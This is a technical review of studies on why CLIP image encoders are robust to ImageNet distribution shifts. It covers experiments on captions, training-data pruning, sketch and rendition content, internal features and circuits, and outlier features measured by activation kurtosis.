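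To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. No suitable dataset existed, so they built ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of the full collection lists the web address of each of its 14.2 million images. They kept the Flickr images in the thousand competition classes, which left 642,147, and then removed any that were missing from the 2012 training set or whose text contained profanity. The final dataset has 463,622 images, a little over a third of that training set, each with the title, description and tags from its Flickr page.

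These captions are much messier than labels. For example, one photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night", a description of more than 170 words, and tags such as "telephone" and "blackandwhite". Still, for 94% of the images, the text contains the name of the ImageNet class.

Fang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on these images, one with CLIP's loss and the captions, and the other with a linear layer and the class labels. The table gives the accuracies of both models and some variants, in percent. The last column gives the ER calculated with the formula for the five-shift average.

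| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of five | ER, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, web captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 9.9 | −1.2 |
| CLIP, web captions, OpenAI's text encoder kept fixed | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 13.1 | −0.5 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a …" as the only caption | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.4 | −2.3 |
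| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 9.2 | −1.1 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 0.6 |

The first row is ImageNet-Captions CLIP, which later sections use as the control for CLIP's outlier features, dominant directions and concept counts. It is 17 points less accurate on ImageNet than the classifier trained on the same photographs, and both models have almost no effective robustness. The classifier trained on 30% of the images is a closer comparison because its ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same as ImageNet-Captions CLIP's. Its accuracy on the shifts is also nearly the same, so training with captions did not make the network more robust.

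Both models probably fall on the ordinary trend because both were trained only on ImageNet photographs. A caption can add that a photograph shows a whippet, who owns it and which beach it is on, but it doesn't provide a model trained without drawings of whippets with information about what they look like.

Results from Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a model can show some robustness even with ImageNet accuracy as low as the 31.5% of ImageNet-Captions CLIP. They tested a ResNet-50 with about the same accuracy after CLIP training on YFCC-15M, and it scores 18% on the shifts, compared with 10% for ImageNet-Captions CLIP. Both models use CLIP's loss and Flickr text, and they differ mainly in which Flickr photographs they were trained on, and how many.

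The run with OpenAI's text encoder strengthens the result. That encoder had already trained on OpenAI's full dataset, so if robustness came from language training, some of it should have carried over to the new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose by 7 points, but ER stayed near zero. The run also shows that taking the classifier matrix $W$ from OpenAI's text encoder doesn't make a model robust if the image encoder has trained only on ImageNet photographs.

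Fang and colleagues still had two possible explanations to test, prompts and the contrastive loss. They evaluated a trained CLIP model more than a hundred times with different class names and templates, some made of random words. Some wordings raised ER, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. To test the loss, they used encoders trained on ImageNet images with contrastive methods that don't use text, such as SimCLRv2 and SimSiam. These had little or no ER. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image and has no contrastive loss, did somewhat better, though still much worse than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues leave the reason open.

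### Robustness without a text encoder

If the choice of images matters and the text doesn't, an encoder that learns from web images alone should also be robust. Fang and colleagues tried this with YFCC-15M, on which CLIP training does produce some effective robustness. Their procedure had two steps:

1. They started from an encoder trained on the YFCC images with SimCLR, a method that uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give the two copies similar vectors and to give different images dissimilar ones.
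2. They searched each title and description for the names of ImageNet classes. An image with exactly one match received that class as its label, and they discarded the rest. They then trained the encoder further as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images that remained, about 11% of the total.

The labels from the second step are poor. One class has a single image and another has 280,351, while 47 classes, including French horn and acorn squash, have none. Accuracy fell when the model trained on these images more than once, probably because many of the labels are wrong.

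Even so, the resulting ViT-B/16 scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the YFCC images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models' average accuracy on the shifted sets is about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy, and Fang and colleagues found that the two have similar effective robustness. Most of the classifier's accuracy must have come from the training step that used no text, because networks trained from scratch on the matched labels stayed below 6% on ImageNet.

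Together, the two experiments rule out the simple explanation that training with language makes a representation robust. Training with captions was not enough to make models robust when the photographs came from ImageNet, and models trained on YFCC's photographs did not need a text encoder to be robust.

These results settle less about the role of language than the paper's title suggests. In the second step, the labels still came from the captions, though they were extracted by a plain text search. The captions also affected which images were included, because YFCC-15M contains only photographs with an English title or description. Fang and colleagues acknowledge an indirect role of this kind, because text makes it possible to train on very varied images without paying people to label them consistently. Both YFCC models are also weak by current standards, so the match between them might not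 hold for larger models or richer captions.

Encoders such as DINOv3 and Web-SSL, both from 2025, make a larger test possible because they learn from very large image collections without captions. Encoders trained without text can't compare an image with class names, so they need an added classifier, usually one trained on ImageNet's labels. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on OpenAI's best CLIP model, that step alone lowered its ER by about 13 points. A fair test would therefore use the same kind of probe on both encoders, ideally with both trained on the same images. If the language-free encoder then matched CLIP on the five shifts, text would look unnecessary at scale as well.

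### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Fang and colleagues did not identify what about web images improves robustness. The least impressive possible explanation is that web collections contain pictures like those in the test sets. For example, ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a model trained on ImageNet, but the web collection LAION-400M contains many sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

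To find out how much these images matter, they removed them and trained again. They measured the similarity $s$ between two images as the cosine between their vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image $t_i$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set $D_S$. They then deleted every web image that was closer to $t_i$ than that. What remains of the web collection $D_L$ is

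$$\tilde{D}_L = \Big\{x \in D_L : \; s(t_i, x) \le \max_{z \in D_S} s(t_i, z) \;\text{ for every test image } t_i \Big\}.$$

Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a particular sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The filter removes every web image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch, then does the same for the rest of the 50,889 sketches, each with its own threshold. Afterwards, no sketch is more similar to a web image than to its closest ImageNet photograph.

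Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images with captions of the form "a photo of a …" to make the two datasets match exactly in this respect. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version. The accuracies below are in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet | A | Average of five | ER, in points |
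|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 21.0 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 19.8 |
| Pruned against all test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 47.4 | 18.8 |

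Removing training images that resemble ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. That is still about 30 points higher than the roughly 14% expected from a supervised ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Removing images that resemble any of the test sets lowered effective robustness by only about 2 points out of 21.

These models saw ImageNet's labels as captions, so they are not strictly zero-shot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the experiment without the ImageNet images and found the same pattern. In those runs, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 42.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.6% to 67.3% on ImageNet-R, and ER fell from about 24 points to 21.

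The three other shifts required little pruning. Images in ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are about as similar to ImageNet's training set as to LAION's, and each shift required removing fewer than 280,000 web images. So close copies in the training data don't explain CLIP's advantage on those photographs.

A weakness of the method is that it measures similarity with the vectors of a CLIP model, the same kind of model it is testing. A larger CLIP encoder gave much the same similarities (rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93), but both models may miss the same similarities. More importantly, the pruning removes only images that are very similar to some test image, and many slightly less similar ones remain. For ImageNet-Sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted 8.9 million LAION images whose similarity came within a tenth of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

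### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping group, examined what happens when a CLIP model is trained without any drawings. To find out, the group first built a classifier to sort a web collection by style. They distinguished natural images from renditions mainly by texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics keep fine texture and count as natural, whereas sketches, paintings and clip art have flat or simplified texture and count as renditions. A third label, ambiguous, covers mixtures such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm.

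One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority vote agreed with the first set of labels for 93%. The group then compared several ways of training a classifier on 13,000 of the labelled images, and chose a different one for each style:

- For natural images, they fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder to choose between the three labels.
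- For renditions, they used a two-way classifier that estimates how much more likely an image is to come from one collection than from another, and applies a threshold to that ratio.

They set both thresholds so that 98% of the validation images that passed were correct. At these thresholds, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural validation images, and the rendition classifier found 35% of the renditions. The strictness suits this experiment because a smaller dataset does little harm, while a few million overlooked sketches would spoil a dataset that is supposed to have none. Filtering LAION-200M gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

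Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with CLIP's method on LAION-Natural and on three other datasets of the same size. Renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images in one of these and 16 million in another, and the third was a random sample of LAION-200M. The test sets needed cleaning too, because some ordinary photographs appear in sets such as ImageNet-R. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets. The natural sets include ImageNet, and the rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet, a collection of images that show the same classes in several styles.

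| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, original sets | Renditions, original sets | Natural, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

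Training without renditions roughly halved accuracy on renditions. On the cleaned test sets, accuracy fell to 45% of that reached by training on the random sample. Accuracy on photographs barely changed. The relative drop was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which makes it less likely that more photographs alone would fix it.

LAION-Natural lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, so comparing it with a random sample does not isolate the effect of removing renditions. Putting 13 million renditions back, still without ambiguous images, recovered all of the lost performance. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the kinds of object in the renditions and the photographs, so the renditions may show some test classes more often.

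Effective robustness shows the same split. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on unfiltered LAION data, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch they were much closer to the ImageNet trend. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to have at least two sources in the training data. One is the presence of drawings and other renditions, and another is something about web photographs that these experiments do not identify. Since the five-shift average combines the effects of both, a single measure of a model's representation might correlate with the average while reflecting only one source.

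Natural images helped models recognise renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, though renditions were still a much more efficient way to raise that accuracy. The best overall mix had roughly equal parts of each, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it should contain slightly more natural images or slightly more renditions.

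This result can be reconciled with the pruning experiment, where removing the sketches closest to the test set lowered accuracy by only 5 points. The later study ran its style classifiers on the earlier study's pruned data and found that at least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were still renditions. The pruning had therefore removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. A CLIP model needs to have seen many sketches, or pictures in a related style, but they don't have to closely resemble the test sketch.

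The 2023 paper emphasises how well CLIP generalises from large and varied data, while the 2024 paper emphasises how much of that generalisation disappears when a style is really new to the model. The second result is more informative about the gap between CLIP and ImageNet models, because ImageNet contains almost no renditions, so they are new to a model trained on it.

### Sketches of some objects but not others

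A training set can also fall between having no sketches and having sketches that resemble the test set. For example, a model might see photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats, and then have to recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) set up this situation deliberately in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

They started with ImageNet-Captions, which contains mostly natural images, and added pictures from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They set aside 15 classes, including axe, banana, lion and saxophone. Each test used pictures of those 15 classes in one style, with all 345 class names as possible answers. For each test style, they trained separate CLIP ResNet-50s on different mixes and kept the size of the training set comparable.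 The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Added to the natural images | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| All other styles, none of the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Test style, 330 other classes only | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All other styles, and test style for 330 other classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
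| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by about 11 points, even though the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. Clip art and paintings accounted for most of the gain, while infographics and doodles added little. Accuracy on paintings did not improve when other styles were added, perhaps because paintings already look fairly similar to photographs. In every column, training on the test classes in the test style clearly raised accuracy further.

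Surprisingly, training on sketches of 330 other classes did not help with sketches of the remaining 15. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model takes a shortcut by learning that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes it has seen in that style. To check, they replaced the DomainNet training sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap with the model that had seen those classes as sketches. So CLIP can, to some extent, combine a known object and a known style that it has not seen together, but the wrong selection of training sketches can hide this ability.

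Kempf and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the 2023 pruning experiment. That experiment removed web images close to each test sketch, but the remaining training data still included sketches of many other things, photographs of every class, and images in many other styles. This mix resembles their most favourable condition. They suggest that this could explain why accuracy fell so little, but don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

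Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels instead of captions, on the same mixes and found the same dependence on varied styles. Adding the other styles but no sketches raised the classifier's accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, and CLIP's from 19.5% to 30.1%. They conclude that CLIP generalises slightly better than the classifiers, possibly because captions carry more information than labels, but their results vary with the test style and the training mix. CLIP was ahead when the training data had natural images only. When the data included the other styles but none of the test style, CLIP was ahead only on sketches, and the classifiers were ahead on clip art, infographics, paintings and quickdraw. When the data included part of the test style, CLIP did better on clip art, paintings, quickdraw and sketches. These numbers are compatible with a modest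 benefit from language, but the mix of styles has a larger effect on both kinds of model.

The absolute accuracies are low and the datasets are small. The base collection has only about half a million images. Kempf and colleagues repeated the clip-art and sketch experiments with two other image encoders, a different contrastive loss, and base collections of up to about ten million captioned web images. Varied styles generally still helped, but less with the larger collections. The largest one already contains many sketches and clip-art images, and with that base even the "natural" condition reached 48% accuracy on sketches.

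### What varied data changes inside the encoder

Kempf and colleagues then looked for signs of these differences in the models' representations. They expected a model that generalises across styles to use the same internal features for a photograph of a lion and a sketch of one.

For the last layer they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes feature strengths $z = \phi(W_f h)$, where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $W_g z$. Training minimises

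$$\lVert h - W_g z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most are zero for any one image. Kempf and colleagues used 4,096 features, four times the length of the activation vector. For each test class, they listed the 5, 10, 15 or 20 strongest features in each style and measured how much the lists overlapped.

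This analysis used the models trained on the largest base collection, because the autoencoder gave poor features for the ImageNet-Captions models. Adding all styles except the test style raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Also adding the test style for the other 330 classes gave increases of 6.9 and 3.4 points over the natural-only model.

Feature sharing thus distinguishes the models trained on varied styles from the one trained on natural images, but it doesn't correctly rank the two varied conditions. The condition with slightly less sharing was slightly more accurate, at 48.7% against 46.1% on clip art and 51.7% against 51.2% on sketches. Differences this small could well be noise, so they don't settle whether feature sharing can predict the ranking.

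The contrast is clearer for Quickdraw, which consists of simple line drawings. CLIP trained on the mix with all styles could learn to classify these doodles, getting 51% right for classes it had seen as doodles, but it got under 2% right for the 15 classes it had not. Its activation vectors for doodles formed a group separate from those for other styles. Kempf and colleagues thought the captions might be responsible for this separation, since half of them named the style ("a doodle of a lion"), so they retrained the model with captions that never mentioned it. The doodles then mixed with the other images at the last layer, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%.

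A model can therefore fail even when its last layer arranges images correctly. This matters because most candidate explanations for robustness are last-layer statistics.

Kempf and colleagues then compared the layers below. For a given layer and two styles, they averaged the activations of each class within each style, which gives two matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per class. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ record how similar every pair of classes is in each style. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two records:

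$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the entries of two such tables vary together. CKA is high if the layer arranges the classes alike in both styles, for example with lions nearer to penguins than to pizzas in doodles as well as in photographs. Quickdraw had the lowest similarity to the other styles, and the difference was larger for the classes that the model had not seen as doodles.

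They also compared which neurons the network relies on for different styles. For each class and style, they estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the correct class's score, and kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer. They then linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. This produced a graph, or circuit, for each combination, such as "lion as a doodle" or "lion as a painting". On a standard measure of graph similarity, quickdraw averaged 0.218 with the other styles, while those other styles averaged 0.268. Quickdraw also shared the fewest important neurons with other styles.

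Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation across styles needs shared features and circuits in the middle of the network, as well as alignment at the end. The evidence fits that view, but it rests heavily on one style, doodles. Infographics had the next-lowest circuit similarity, 0.246, and low accuracy too, but they may simply be hard to classify, since their accuracy stays below 22% even when the model has trained on the test classes in that style. Doodles also look less like photographs than paintings do, and that alone could produce both the separate circuits and the poor generalisation. Testing whether shared circuits themselves improve generalisation would require making a trained model share more or less between styles without changing its data, then measuring its accuracy on the unseen classes again.

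## Outlier features in the final layer

The experiments on training data link much of CLIP's robustness to varied web images, but they don't show how an encoder trained on such images differs from one trained on ImageNet. In *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found one difference, which is that a few values in a CLIP model's activation vector for a single image are much larger than the rest. They call these coordinates outlier features, a term from research on large language models.

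In language models, outlier features are mainly an engineering problem. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer of a network adds up many products, one per coordinate. If a few coordinates are far larger than the others, low-precision arithmetic can't represent all the products accurately, so the model is harder to compress. Crabbé and colleagues argue that outlier features in image encoders are also a sign of robustness to ImageNet's distribution shifts.

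### The models

The 2023 version of the study covers 28 models. Twelve are zero-shot CLIP models from the OpenCLIP collection. Between them, they use four encoders (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32) and six training sets: OpenAI's private data, YFCC-15M, CC-12M (12 million captioned web images), LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp.

Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each zero-shot model for ten passes over ImageNet's labelled images. They also obtained one supervised ImageNet model per encoder, downloading existing ones for the vision transformers. They trained the two supervised ResNets themselves, because CLIP's ResNets differ slightly from the standard design and no public supervised models used CLIP's version. The models compared for each encoder therefore share an architecture and differ in how they were trained.

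In 2024, Crabbé and colleagues published a version of the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under a new title, *Interpreting CLIP*. This version covers 39 models, including 16 robust zero-shot encoders, and adds a CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions as a control with no effective robustness (ER).

### How kurtosis detects outlier features

To detect outlier features, Crabbé and colleagues use activation kurtosis, a measure already in use for language models. For an activation vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $\mu(h)$ be the mean of the coordinates and $\sigma(h)$ their standard deviation. The kurtosis, averaged over $N$ images, is

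$$\overline{\text{kurtosis}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu(h^{(n)})}{\sigma(h^{(n)})}\right]^4 .$$

For each image, the formula expresses every coordinate as a number of standard deviations from the mean, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results. The fourth power gives large values much more weight, so a coordinate two standard deviations from the mean adds 16 to the inner sum, while one ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of about 3, and distributions with heavier tails have more (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024).

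Suppose 511 of an activation vector's 512 coordinates are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last coordinate is 20.

1. The mean of the coordinates is about 20/512, or 0.04.
2. Their variance is about (511 + 20²)/512, or 1.78.
3. The average fourth power of the deviations from the mean is about (511 × 3 + 19.96⁴)/512, or 313. The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian value.
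4. The kurtosis is 313 divided by the square of the variance, which gives about 99.

Without the large coordinate, the kurtosis would be about 3, and if that coordinate were 10 instead of 20, it would be about 16. But kurtosis doesn't measure how many outlier features there are. With two coordinates at 20 it is about 95, and with ten it is about 39, because each additional large value also increases the standard deviation. A very high kurtosis therefore means one or a few coordinates dominate the vector.

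Kurtosis also depends on the number of coordinates, so values for encoders of different widths are not directly comparable. The kurtosis of $d$ coordinates cannot exceed about $d-2$, which it reaches when all coordinates but one are equal. OpenAI's ViT-B models output 512 numbers and its ResNet-50 outputs 1,024, so their limits are about 510 and 1,022. The same outlier gives different results even far below these limits. If the other coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, a single value of 20 gives a kurtosis of about 99 among 512 coordinates but only about 82 among 1,024.

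Crabbé and colleagues describe the outlier features as typically several orders of magnitude above the average activation. This comparison exaggerates how extreme they are, because positive and negative coordinates largely cancel in the average. In the example, the outlier is 512 times the average but only 20 times the standard deviation of the other coordinates. The highest kurtosis in the 2023 results is 81.0. In a vector of 512 coordinates, a single value about 18 times the standard deviation of the rest would be enough to produce that kurtosis.

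### Kurtosis in robust and non-robust models

Crabbé and colleagues computed the kurtosis on ImageNet's own test images, not on any of the five shifts. The table shows each model's ER in percentage points, followed by its kurtosis. Each encoder has one supervised model, listed in its first row.

| Encoder | CLIP training data | Zero-shot: ER / kurtosis | Fine-tuned: ER / kurtosis | Supervised: ER / kurtosis |
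|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 21 / 73.6 | 8 / 4.6 | <1 / 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 7 / 8.0 | 1 / 3.9 | |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 14 / 8.2 | 7 / 4.0 | |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 24 / 32.1 | 11 / 3.4 | <1 / 2.9 |
| ResNet-101 | YFCC-15M | 9 / 7.3 | 3 / 3.5 | |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 31 / 81.0 | 14 / 3.4 | 2 / 4.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 24 / 10.9 | 13 / 3.4 | |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 26 / 25.2 | 12 / 3.7 | |
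| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 27 / 24.3 | 15 / 3.1 | |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 24 / 74.6 | 10 / 3.1 | 1 / 3.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 24 / 19.5 | 13 / 3.1 | |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 27 / 12.1 | 12 / 3.2 | |

Kurtosis is higher in all the zero-shot models than in any of the fine-tuned or supervised models. The lowest value for a zero-shot model is 7.3, and the highest for the others is 4.6. This pattern holds for both transformers and ResNets. Fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet reduces its kurtosis from 81.0 to 3.4, close to the value for Gaussian coordinates, and more than halves its ER.

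In the 2024 version, Crabbé and colleagues also checked two CoCa models, which learn both to write captions and to match them with images. Their kurtosis was 12.0 and 15.5 zero-shot, and 3.6 and 4.6 after fine-tuning. The pattern therefore holds for at least one close variant of CLIP's training method.

Kurtosis is a poor measure of robustness for the fine-tuned models. They keep 1 to 15 points of ER, but their kurtosis is at most slightly higher than that of supervised vision transformers. Nine of the twelve have a higher ER than the zero-shot ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M but a lower kurtosis. Among the vision transformers, higher ER even goes with lower kurtosis. The supervised ViT-B/16 has an ER of 2 points and a kurtosis of 4.2, while its fine-tuned counterparts have an ER of 12 to 15 points and a kurtosis of 3.1 to 3.7. Outlier features of the kind that kurtosis detects therefore don't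 explain why CLIP models keep part of their robustness during fine-tuning.

Another exception is the YFCC classifier that Fang and colleagues built without a text encoder. Crabbé and colleagues measured an ER of 4 points for it but a kurtosis of only 3.4. They still count it in favour of their account because it relies heavily on a few directions in the representation. But that differs from having outlier coordinates, and by kurtosis alone the classifier is somewhat robust without having outlier features.

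These exceptions suggest that training on class labels could also explain the 2023 results by removing outlier features, whether or not those features are related to robustness. All the low-kurtosis models, including the YFCC classifier, finished their training on class labels, and none of the high-kurtosis models did.

ImageNet-Captions CLIP helps separate these explanations because it never trained on class labels. Crabbé and colleagues report in the 2024 version that they found outlier features only in robust models, so this control doesn't have them. Training with CLIP's loss and without labels is therefore not enough to produce outlier features. This is the study's best evidence for a link with robustness, but the control is a weak model trained on fewer than half a million images, while the twelve zero-shot models each trained on at least 12 million. Outlier features might simply need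 much more training data to develop.

The two versions also make different claims. In 2023, Crabbé and colleagues wrote that all robust models have outlier features. The fine-tuned models and the YFCC classifier contradict this unless "robust" means highly robust. In 2024, they wrote that outlier features occurred only in robust models. This claim allows for robust models without outlier features and fits the evidence better.

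### Kurtosis does not rank the robust models well

If outlier features were closely tied to robustness, zero-shot models with higher kurtosis should tend to have higher ER. Crabbé and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two, but Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from their published values for the twelve zero-shot models, is about 0.6. This measure is 1 if kurtosis and ER put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

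Three models account for this correlation. The two YFCC models and the CC-12M model have the lowest ER, between 7 and 14 points, and also the lowest kurtosis. Their ImageNet accuracies are also much lower, at 32% to 36%, compared with at least 60% for the others. Among the remaining nine models, which all have an ER of 21 points or more, the rank correlation is about 0.

In that group, kurtosis differs most clearly between OpenAI's models and the rest. OpenAI's four models have an average kurtosis of 65 and an average ER of 25 points, while the five trained on LAION or DataComp have an average kurtosis of 18 and an average ER of 26 points. Something in OpenAI's data or training procedure seems to produce larger outliers without making the models more robust.

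A comparison within each encoder avoids the problem of different widths and removes encoder size as an explanation. The results vary:

- For ViT-B/16, the orders nearly agree. OpenAI's model has the highest values on both measures and the LAION-400M model the lowest, while the two in between are very close.
- For ViT-B/32, the LAION-2B model has the highest ER and the lowest kurtosis. OpenAI's model has about six times its kurtosis and an ER 3 points lower.
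- For ResNet-50, the orders agree, but the sizes of the differences don't. Replacing YFCC-15M with CC-12M doubles the ER from 7 to 14 points and raises the kurtosis only from 8.0 to 8.2.

ImageNet accuracy, which also requires no shifted images, predicts ER better. Its rank correlation with ER is 0.86 for the twelve zero-shot models and 0.66 for the nine most robust. The correlation remains even though ER is supposed to remove the effect of ImageNet accuracy, because ER removes the trend of supervised models, and zero-shot models that are better overall also tend to lie further above that trend.

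All of these coefficients are imprecise. With only nine models, a coefficient anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7 could arise by chance, and the published ER values are rounded, which creates several ties. The models also share training sets and encoders, so they are not independent observations. The data give no support for using either kurtosis or ER to rank strong zero-shot models by the other, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated among these models.

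Crabbé and colleagues have some evidence for a graded relationship, because kurtosis and ER both tend to fall as they move a model's weights from the zero-shot version towards the fine-tuned one. But this evidence compares stages between two versions of one model, while the rank correlation compares separately trained models.

### Whether the same coordinates are large for every image

Crabbé and colleagues calculate kurtosis separately for each image and then take the average. A high average could therefore mean either that the same coordinate is large for every image or that each image has its own large coordinate. In the first case, the large value might be little more than a constant that the encoder adds to every representation. In the second, it could carry information about the image's content.

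He and colleagues define kurtosis in a way that distinguishes the two. They first calculate the typical size of each coordinate over all the inputs,

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} X_{\alpha,j}^2},$$

where $X_{\alpha,j}$ is coordinate $j$ for input $\alpha$, and then compute

$$\text{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\big)^2}.$$

This version runs from 1, when all coordinates have the same typical size, to $d$, when one coordinate is far larger than the rest. Suppose 512 images each have one coordinate at 20 and the others at about 1. If the large coordinate is the same in every image, the result is about 99. If it is different in each image, all the $s_j$ are equal and the result is 1. The average that Crabbé and colleagues use is about 99 in both cases.

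He et al. applied their measure mainly to language models, but other research suggests that in CLIP the same coordinates are large for most images. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied the 512 coordinates of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They used the vectors before the model scales them to length one. The average image vector is 0.94 times as long as the vector of standard deviations, whereas it would be close to zero if the coordinates varied around zero. This is mostly because a few coordinates lie far from zero and vary little by comparison.

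The average squared length of the image vectors is the squared length of their mean plus the sum of the coordinates' variances. Since the ratio is 0.94, the mean contributes 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²), or about 47%. This part is the same for every photograph, and a few coordinates account for much of it.

Some of these coordinates seem to indicate whether the input is an image or a text. Levi and Gilboa found nine such coordinates, whose values differ clearly between images and captions. Two of them, numbers 93 and 134, separate all the MS-COCO images from all the captions with a straight line. Every input to a zero-shot image classifier is an image, so this information can't help it tell one class from another.

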